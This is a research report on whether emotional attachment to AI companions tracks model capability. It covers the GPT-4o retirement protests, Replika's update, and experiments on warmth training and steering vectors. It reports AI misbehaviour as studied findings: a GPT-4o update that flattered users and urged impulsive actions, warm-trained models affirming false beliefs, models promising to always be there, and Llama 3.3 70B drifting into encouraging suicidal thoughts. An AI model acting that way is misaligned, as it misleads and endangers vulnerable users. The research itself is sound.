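Results from a test called ECBench suggest that instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) gave 32 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure anxiety and avoidance in close relationships. The answers of 26 models fit a "secure" attachment style, and those of the other six fit a "preoccupied" one, meaning anxious but eager for closeness. Attachment in this questionnaire concerns how a model describes itself, while in this report it concerns how users feel.

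The study covered only ten systems, made up of four models and six versions prompted to adopt a particular attachment style. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the four models, scored 4.04 out of 5 without such a prompt, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.03) and higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro (3.87) and Grok 4.1 Fast (3.64). With a "secure" prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.45, the highest of the ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 4.34 with a "preoccupied" prompt and 2.31 with a "dismissing" one, a difference about five times the gap between the best and worst unprompted models.

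That doesn't show that an old model supports people better than a new one, because language models played both sides of these conversations and produced the scores. Four human annotators rated a sample of 192 conversations from six of the systems and ranked Gemini first. Old and new models may differ in ways that AI judges overlook.

Emotional skill may not even be a single ability. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed et al., 2026), 11 people held 200 real conversations with anonymous models and reported their emotions and preferences after each turn. Eleven models then tried to predict those reports. In one task, the models tried to rank three replies in the same order as the participant, and were scored by rank correlation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best at +0.34, while five models had negative averages. GPT-5.4 scored lowest at −0.14, although it came third in CompanionBench.

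One of the three replies was the participant's own rewrite, so a model biased towards polished AI prose over a person's own words could easily get the order wrong. Predicting preferences is also a different task from writing a good reply. But the models' rankings on recognising emotions, predicting preferences and writing replies were largely independent, and Opus 4.7 came last at judging which specific behaviours the participants had wanted. The near-perfect correlation in the original EQ-Bench may therefore reflect its exam-style questions more than emotional skill in general. Lubrano and colleagues also question whether that test isolates emotional intelligence, though their study had only 11 participants and its rankings could change in a larger group.

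### Good support and attachment

Supporting someone well is different from making them attached, but the two could well be connected, because people may confide in a model that understands them and come back to it. Kirk and colleagues included feeling understood as one of the items in their measure of attachment. More capable models could in this way elicit more attachment without anyone training them to.

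However, good support can make people need the supporter less. Someone who repairs a friendship with a model's help may stop using the model every day, whereas a model that flatters them and promises always to be there may keep them coming back. *CompanionBench* puts such promises in its most serious category of error because they foster dependence, and they made up nearly 99% of the errors in that category. The deductions for these errors don't affect the main ranking, but the score for boundaries and safety also penalises them. A model could therefore lose points for behaviour that makes people attached to it.

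Willingness to share private things is one sign of attachment. In CompanionBench, the average depth of disclosure that a model reached correlated only weakly with its skill ranking (0.33 in English and 0.25 in Chinese), partly because the depths hardly varied and no model came close to the most private layer on average. A more important limitation is that the researchers designed the simulated people to open up in response to good support and withdraw after bad support. Real people may not follow that rule, since some of ELIZA's users became emotionally involved with a program that understood nothing they typed.

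ECBench's closest measure of attachment is a rating of willingness to continue the conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo with a "fearful" prompt had the same overall score as Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.03), but a higher rating for willingness to continue (4.40 against 4.09) and a slightly lower one for making the participant feel understood (3.98 against 4.03). This is only weak evidence, because the participants who gave these ratings were language models, and Zhou, Guan and Zhang acknowledge that their metrics don't cover dependence in long-term use.

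GPT-4o is the most striking mismatch between the two outcomes. It did far better in *HEART* than in CompanionBench, finishing just below the best human supporter. Even so, eight of the other 14 models with published capability scores ranked above it. The tests left out ChatGPT's memory and months of shared history, but GPT-4o's mediocre results suggest that exceptional skill at emotional support was not why people missed it.

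## What happened when more capable models replaced GPT-4o?

The replacement of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of people missing a less capable model after a more capable one replaced it. The case is hard to interpret because the people who protested had used GPT-4o for months and, at first, had used its successor for only hours.

### From replacement to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and cut off access to earlier versions. One user told The Guardian that the change was "like somebody just moved all of the furniture in your house".

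Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon replied to the protests on Reddit with "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Fortune, 2026). Within days the company restored the model, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. So people who wanted GPT-4o for emotional support could no longer count on getting it.

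OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other models. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it had improved the personalities of newer models, partly in response to the August complaints. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI gave more notice for some later retirements, including 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

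GPT-4o remained available through the API, OpenAI's interface for developers, and some users set up their own versions there. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026). The earliest API version was due to close on 23 October, and one supporter was asking OpenAI to release the trained model so that people could run it themselves.

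The 0.1% figure probably understates demand for GPT-4o, because only paying users could choose the model. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Choosing GPT-4o also took some effort, since newer models were the default. But like Chai's retention figures, the 0.1% figure doesn't measure attachment.

### What the protesters wrote

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed relational attachment, such as describing GPT-4o as a friend, and 13% expressed instrumental dependence, meaning the user relied on it for work or other tasks. Nearly half of the posts about instrumental dependence also expressed attachment. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the study's ten codes.

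Lai also found that posts complaining about the loss of choice were more likely than other posts to make claims about users' rights (27.7% versus 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. So some of the protest was about how OpenAI treated its customers, and the volume of posts is a poor measure of attachment.

Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the GPT-4o family, to classify the posts according to written rules. It labeled 22,879 of them as giving an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, with up to two reasons per post.

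| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and response quality | 30.6% |
| Users' rights | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

Relationships were the most common reason, but nearly two-thirds of these posts gave only other reasons. The exact shares are provisional. So far, one human researcher has recoded 200 posts. Agreement between the researcher's codes and the majority classification from five models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

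Posting peaked in February 2026, around GPT-4o's final retirement. By then users had been able to try the newer models for six months and had received two weeks' notice, so surprise can't explain all of the protest. But those still posting may have been the most attached, since anyone who had come to like GPT-5 had little reason to continue.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o was replaced. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Both groups lost the same model at the same time, so the gap probably has more to do with the users than with the model's general capability. Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users see themselves more in terms of their relationships.

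But the study didn't measure culture, and different kinds of people may post about AI in each language. Naito's coding rules may also have widened the gap, because they put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese.

All three studies sampled people who were already talking about losing GPT-4o. Satisfied users had no reason to post #keep4o, and the average account in Wu's data posted almost ten times. The 27% in Lai's study is therefore a share of posts by protesters and their critics, not of GPT-4o's users. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many users were attached to the model. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small ethnography of online discussions, notes that many people praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable.

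### Were the newer models less empathetic?

Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 generation. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to the AI. Each model went through every script five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. An automated judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 on six measures, four of which appear below.

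| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

The differences in empathy and boundaries were not statistically significant, but safety did change. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger. They were also more willing to give advice best left to a professional. In one script, a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's crisis-detection score averaged 3.6 on the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

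These results and GPT-4o's near-bottom rank in CompanionBench are evidence against the idea that it was better at recognising and validating feelings. But the models could still have differed in ways that users would call empathy and the judge did not score, such as humour, affection or flattery. The researchers also instructed every model to be warm, which may have hidden differences in how warm each was by default. Average empathy scores were close to 9, which left little room for any model to score well above the others.

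The study tested GPT-5-mini, while many protesters were complaining about the full GPT-5. No human raters checked the scores, and the first author founded the company that makes the automated judge. The crisis-detection result is more convincing than the empathy result because the test found a clear difference despite these limits.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that people preferred GPT-4o because it was less consistent. They argue that its best moments were memorable, while users didn't notice its failures. But the study has no data on what users remembered, and o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's. Keeman and Keeman account for o4-mini by saying it was mainly a model for developers, so few consumers saw its best moments. However, o4-mini was also available in ChatGPT until OpenAI retired it on the same day as GPT-4o.

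### Grief after other companions changed

Before GPT-4o was replaced, people had already mourned a chatbot after an update that didn't involve a more capable model. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors. Luka, Replika's owner, responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how companions that used to reciprocate now replied "let's change the subject". In late March, Luka let users who had joined before February switch back.

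In the same paper, 101 Replika users recruited from Reddit reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. A survey soon after the update found that people who felt their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of the research.

De Freitas and other researchers later compared the Replika update with the launch of GPT-5 by classifying 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*, Harvard University). The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Expressions of sadness and anger about a loss rose on both forums. Among posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT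 forum mentioned mental health.

Few posts overall mentioned mental health. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), an earlier analysis of the Replika forum found that their share rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, or about one post in 150.

The change in Replika drew the stronger reaction. It happened 15 months before GPT-4o was released, so it almost certainly involved less capable models. That fits the view that attachment doesn't depend closely on general capability. But Replika is built for intimate relationships, and its users experienced something like a rejection from a partner, while negative posts about GPT-5 would include ordinary complaints about a new product. The study can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the app and the people who chose it.

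On 15 July 2026, the day new rules on human-like AI services took effect in China, at least two major platforms there removed companions that users had built. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a news feature based on more than ten interviews, describes people who grieved for them as lovers. Some copied years of conversation into programs on their own computers. Others chose not to because they believed a copy with the same memories would not be the same companion.

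### Why did people miss GPT-4o?

GPT-4o may have had more of some quality that leads people to bond with a model, such as warmth or flattery, than GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and Boles describes GPT-5 as reportedly colder and less sycophantic. OpenAI had also rolled back an especially flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, which suggests that the company's own tests found a difference. Keeman and Keeman's results suggest that clinical empathy is unlikely to be this quality, but they don't rule out warmth, flattery or affection.

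Another possibility is that people would mourn any partner they had come to know well. The Replika and Chinese cases support this, since those systems were very different from GPT-4o. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, describes grief after server shutdowns, memory wipes and new content filters. Familiarity would also explain why a better model didn't console users, who had no history with it.

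OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o, but its announcement gave a special explanation only for GPT-4o. This could mean that GPT-4o's manner made people attached to it. But GPT-4o had also been the default for 451 days, unlike the other two, so people had had far more time to get used to it.

The loss of settings, memories and workflows seems less important for attachment. When GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February, users kept their old conversations and custom versions, which moved to newer models. They lost the way GPT-4o responded to that material. Lai quotes one user who wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." But *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people tried to preserve companions after disruptive updates by writing behavioural instructions or moving to another platform, so some users thought at least part of a companion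 could survive a change of model. Lost workflows matter more for the 13% of posts in Lai's study that expressed instrumental dependence.

Finally, the newer models may have been worse at tasks that people valued. Some posts in Lai's study called GPT-5 less creative, and OpenAI mentioned users who relied on GPT-4o for creative ideas. Altman later acknowledged complaints about GPT-5.2's writing and said the company had prioritised reasoning, programming and tool use, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and Other ChatGPT Models Next Month*. A model can score higher on general capability and still be worse for someone writing a novel. But only six of the 150 posts in Naito's study were mainly about performance, and poor writing doesn't explain why people described losing a friend.

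The most plausible explanation is a combination of GPT-4o's manner and users' long familiarity with it, with complaints about quality and lost choice adding to the protest. The case shows that attachment doesn't automatically transfer to a more capable successor. Testing whether GPT-4o would elicit more attachment than GPT-5 from people new to both would take a randomised trial.

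## Can training change warmth and leave general capability intact?

GPT-4o's manner changed repeatedly while it was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI gave it five major updates in its first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness and each involving new post-training, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). If a company can change a model's manner this way without changing what it knows, that would explain how users' attachment to a model can change independently of its capability. On this account, a model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training on text and most of its social behaviour from post-training. The division isn't clean, since developers also use post-training to improve mathematics and coding.

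Experiments largely support the view that training can change a model's warmth and leave its general capability intact, when capability is measured by standard benchmarks. But models trained to be warmer also tend to make more mistakes in conversation, particularly with users who are sad or hold false beliefs.

### From people's preferences to a model's manner

Developers usually begin post-training by having the model imitate good replies. Then they collect people's judgements, for example by showing someone two replies to the same message and asking which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score, r. In the most common version, the predicted chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

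P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Next, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty normally stops the language model from changing too much.

Suppose two replies contain the same correct facts, and people choose the warmer one 60% of the time. The reward model fits this by scoring the warmer reply 0.41 higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the warmer reply by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model initially wrote both replies equally often, it would now write the warmer one 60% of the time with β = 1, matching the raters' choices. With β = 0.1, the odds would grow 58-fold and it would write the warmer one 98% of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore become nearly constant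 behaviour without any change in what the model knows. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the effect would usually be weaker.

Training can introduce a preference for agreement in the same way. Someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that agrees with it, and someone who can't check an answer may judge it by its tone. Brief comparisons also favour a friendly manner more than long use does. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than distant ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

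### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The company says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

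A few days later, OpenAI explained that it trains GPT-4o on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2 points. Changing the weights is enough to reverse which reply the model learns to favor, even if the model's knowledge and both signals stay the same.

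OpenAI's tests before launch, which included mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Neither result revealed the model's sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead.

OpenAI's account is an early assessment of the company's own mistake. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no scores from before and after. The case illustrates how user feedback could change a model's manner, but it can't show how much of the change came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

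### Fine-tuning five models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured such a change under controlled conditions. They took 1,617 shared ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer while keeping its content. The conversations covered factual, creative, technical and advice requests, as well as refusals, so that models trained on the rewrites wouldn't learn to be warm in only one kind of task.

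The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, an older model, to estimate whether each text was more likely to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

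Ibrahim and colleagues compared the original and warm models on four sets of questions with verifiable answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The size of the increase depended heavily on what else the user wrote.

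| The user's message | Extra errors from warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a wrong answer the user believes | 11.0 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. But the gap was clearly larger when users expressed sadness than when they only asked the question. Warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a wrong belief. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the earlier version of the paper, includes a reply from the warm Mistral-Small about who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The model apologised for a mix-up, told the user they were right and wrongly named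 John Swinney, who succeeded the leader who resigned.

Ibrahim and colleagues then checked whether the training had damaged the models more generally. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, stayed about the same, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

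To find out whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on cold versions of the replies. According to the earlier version of the paper, they made these by removing the warmth from the warm replies. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition. This is good evidence that the content of the warm replies mattered, and that fine-tuning on these conversations wasn't harmful in itself. But the cold instructions also asked for concise, direct answers, so the two versions differed in more than warmth.

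The warm models made more trivia errors even when nobody suggested a wrong answer. Recalling facts is part of general capability, so this makes it harder to claim that capability stayed intact. The models may still have known the answers and been less careful in giving them. Their stable MMLU scores don't prove this, because choosing an answer from a list is easier than answering an open question.

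### Was warmth really the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data caused most of the decline. Casual chats with ChatGPT differ greatly from test questions, so training on them could lower a model's test scores whatever the tone. To check this, they trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of the data kept the original replies, another used warm rewrites, and a third matched the tone to the task, such as a direct tone for mathematics.

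The table shows changes in accuracy averaged over the three models, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −13.3 | −8.0 | −6.0 |

Training on the original replies hurt scores as much as training on the warm ones. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models for warmth on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Scores on the same four tests barely changed, and no model lost more than 4 points on any of them.

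This is a serious objection to attributing every lost point to warmth, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier results. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as much data, and both make damage from fine-tuning more likely. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger models and found little or no harm. They didn't run it on Llama-8b, the model whose MMLU score fell, so the objection is strongest for small models.

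Prompts also help tell the explanations apart, because a prompt can't make a model forget anything. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warm prompts could increase errors, though less consistently than training did. But the same kind of prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because detailed instructions led it to reason more carefully. Warm instructions can evidently hurt accuracy, but the effect depends on the model and the task.

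Shi and colleagues also tested honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Models trained to be warm everywhere scored lower than those trained to match their tone to the task in all six comparisons (three models and two datasets). With the dataset whose examples resembled the test questions, warm training lowered honesty by 9 to 23 points, while trivia and medical scores hardly moved. This fits the view that warmth affects the answers a model gives more than the knowledge it has. The comparison isn't perfect, because the matched-tone data also included firm replies to users who wanted agreement.

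Their sycophancy test is less informative because the original models already gave the agreeable answer at least 93% of the time, which left little room for warmth to increase sycophancy. Shi and colleagues did find a weakness in the GPT-2 warmth measure, which picked the reply that people considered more empathetic only 31% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues also used human ratings, so their claim that the models became warmer doesn't depend on that measure alone.

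### Building a steering vector

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, which makes side effects hard to rule out. Kirk and colleagues left the parameters of Llama-3.1-70B alone and learned a single steering vector, v, for relationship-seeking behaviour. During use, they added it to the model's internal activations, h, at layer 31:

h′ = h + λv.

The multiplier λ sets the strength, and negative values make the model more distant.

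To find v, the researchers had language models write 16,141 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply (r₊) and a distant reply (r₋) to the same message. They then adjusted v to minimise the average of

−log σ( dβ [ log( π(r₊ | h + dv) / π(r₊ | h) ) − log( π(r₋ | h + dv) / π(r₋ | h) ) ] ).

Here π is the probability the model gives to a reply, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. The direction d is randomly +1 or −1, so training makes the same vector work in both directions. When d is +1, adding v must make the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the distant one less likely. When d is −1, subtracting v must do the opposite.

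Kirk and colleagues trained vectors for different layers and for a smaller Llama model, then chose the one that best balanced a strong effect with coherent text. They had 297 people read conversations and hold their own with the model at multipliers from −1.5 to +1.5. Ratings of how warm, sociable and personal the model seemed rose steadily with the multiplier, but ratings of how coherent, clear and grammatical it was showed no significant trend. Any later difference in attachment was therefore unlikely to come from the model writing worse at some settings.

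The vector that increased relationship-seeking also increased sycophancy. The score on the sycophancy benchmark, one of twelve, rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The month-long trial used only the range from −1 to +1, but if sycophancy rose evenly with λ, it would still have risen by about 34 percentage points over that range. So people who became attached to the relationship-seeking versions may have done so partly because those versions agreed with them more.

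The link could come from the training examples, if the language models that wrote them made the friendly replies more agreeable too. Models could also learn the link from human writing, where people often soften the truth to keep a relationship pleasant. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their warm models. Neither study tested these explanations.

### How far can steering go before capability suffers?

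*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) searched for the strongest steering that would keep capability loss within a fixed limit. It tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal but not warmth, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj computed each steering vector as the average difference between the model's activations for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that showed its opposite, a simpler method than the one Kirk and colleagues used.

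Raj steered every behaviour up and down in every model, 56 cases in total. In each case, Raj searched for the strongest setting that kept losses on three knowledge and common-sense tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested that setting on new questions.

| Allowed loss (points) | Cases with a usable setting | Cases that held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 |
| 3 | 55 | 40 |
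| 5 | 56 | 43 |

To hold up, a setting had to change the behaviour and keep the loss in capability within the allowed limit. At the strictest limit, the behavioural change almost always carried over, so most settings that failed did so on the capability requirement. Some of them may have failed even though their true loss was under 1 point, because Raj required statistical confidence that it was, which is hard to achieve with about 1,500 questions per test.

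Abilities outside the three protected tests declined more. With an allowed loss of 3 points, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average suggests that the loss is real. So a claim that steering leaves capability intact applies only to the abilities someone has tested.

This is less of a problem for the vector that Kirk and colleagues built, since their twelve benchmarks included GSM8K and their model was much larger. But they found greater losses at λ = ±1.5 than within ±1, which limits how far a developer could push a model's manner by this method. That limit may matter little for attachment, which peaked at λ = 0.5.

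### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines where a model's default manner falls among the characters it can play. Lu and colleagues had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. The roles differed most along a direction with fantastical characters at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, and the default assistant was close to the consultant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average across the other roles.

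Something like this axis seems to exist before post-training. Steering two base models along it made them complete phrases such as "My job is to" more often with supportive, professional roles like therapist or consultant. Post-training therefore seems to select and adjust a character the model already learned from text. This supports the idea that manner is a choice among characters, but it also means the initial training determines which characters are available. A more capable model might play them better, but this study didn't test that.

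The default character is only loosely fixed. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end of the scale when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

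To prevent such drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum, τ, for how far the activations point along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

In this formula, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position on it. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to bring the position up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. The researchers applied this at 8 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B. The intervention cut harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

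Here too, behaviour changed a lot while benchmark scores stayed level. But the 60% figure comes from prompts designed to make a model adopt a harmful persona, while the evidence for emotional conversations consists of individual examples. The axis also doesn't measure warmth. Llama's default assistant is close to traits such as patient and supportive, so keeping a model near that default would not necessarily make it cold.

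### Level benchmarks, less reliable conversations

The trade-off between support and accuracy persists in recent models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on whether they go along with users who are wrong and whether they validate users who deserve it. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then withheld warranted validation significantly more often. In a smaller test of four models, two still withheld it more often when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

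More careful training might do better than prompts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Shi and colleagues got encouraging results with a tone matched to the task, though honesty still fell in two of their three models when they used the examples that resembled the test questions. Rewarding empathy directly raised empathy but lowered factual recall and honesty, although this was a single training run on one small model.

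Warmth is only partly independent of capability. Developers can make a model much warmer while its scores on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K barely change, so those scores are a poor guide to its warmth. But the same training can make the model less reliable when a sad user asks a question or states a mistaken belief, and a developer who ran only the standard benchmarks would miss the problem.

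## What makes people become attached over weeks of use?

Training and steering can make a model warmer while its benchmark scores stay almost level. The best evidence on how people respond to that warmth after the first few conversations is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. A warmer manner increased attachment up to a point, and so did talking about personal matters. But people's responses to the same model varied widely.

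### A month with one model at five settings

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths of the steering vector, from −1 (distant) through 0 (unmodified) to +1 (strongly relationship-seeking). They also randomised whether the person discussed their own life or UK policy, and whether the model received summaries of earlier conversations. The conversations took place on weekdays and lasted 5 to 10 minutes each. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% were still taking part on the final day, and dropout was similar in every group.

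In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. People weren't randomised between the two studies, so comparing one session with a month of use gives weaker evidence than comparing the five settings with each other.

Every Friday, participants in the month-long study rated seven statements from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the ratings into four measures. The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two distant ones.

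| Measure | What participants rated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI, feeling understood, and feeling that it was aware of their thoughts | +10.34 |
| Reliance | Wishing to bring it problems between sessions, and having used its information or advice | +2.71 |
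| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |

Separation distress, the researchers' core measure, is the closest of the four to what people ordinarily mean by attachment. The others are less specific to attachment, since someone can also act on good advice from a stranger. Comfort in sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 across all conditions, while the other measures averaged between 42 and 50, so people didn't seem to need much of a bond before they felt able to confide.

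The 6-point difference in sadness isn't a comparison with the unmodified model, so it doesn't show how much attachment a company would add by making an ordinary chatbot warmer.

### The choice to say goodbye

People may report sadness out of politeness, so Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants would give up some of their time. After the last task, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could finish immediately or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. Of those who took part for the month, 44% stayed. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left, so the distress people reported was associated with whether they stayed.

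The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. If 44% said goodbye after a month, about 28% did so after one session, so politeness probably explains many of the goodbyes.

The relationship-seeking versions didn't receive significantly more goodbyes than the distant ones, because many people also stayed to say goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of those who did felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings. Perhaps some had hoped for a warmer ending. The goodbye task is better evidence that the questionnaire measured real attachment than that a warm manner caused that attachment.

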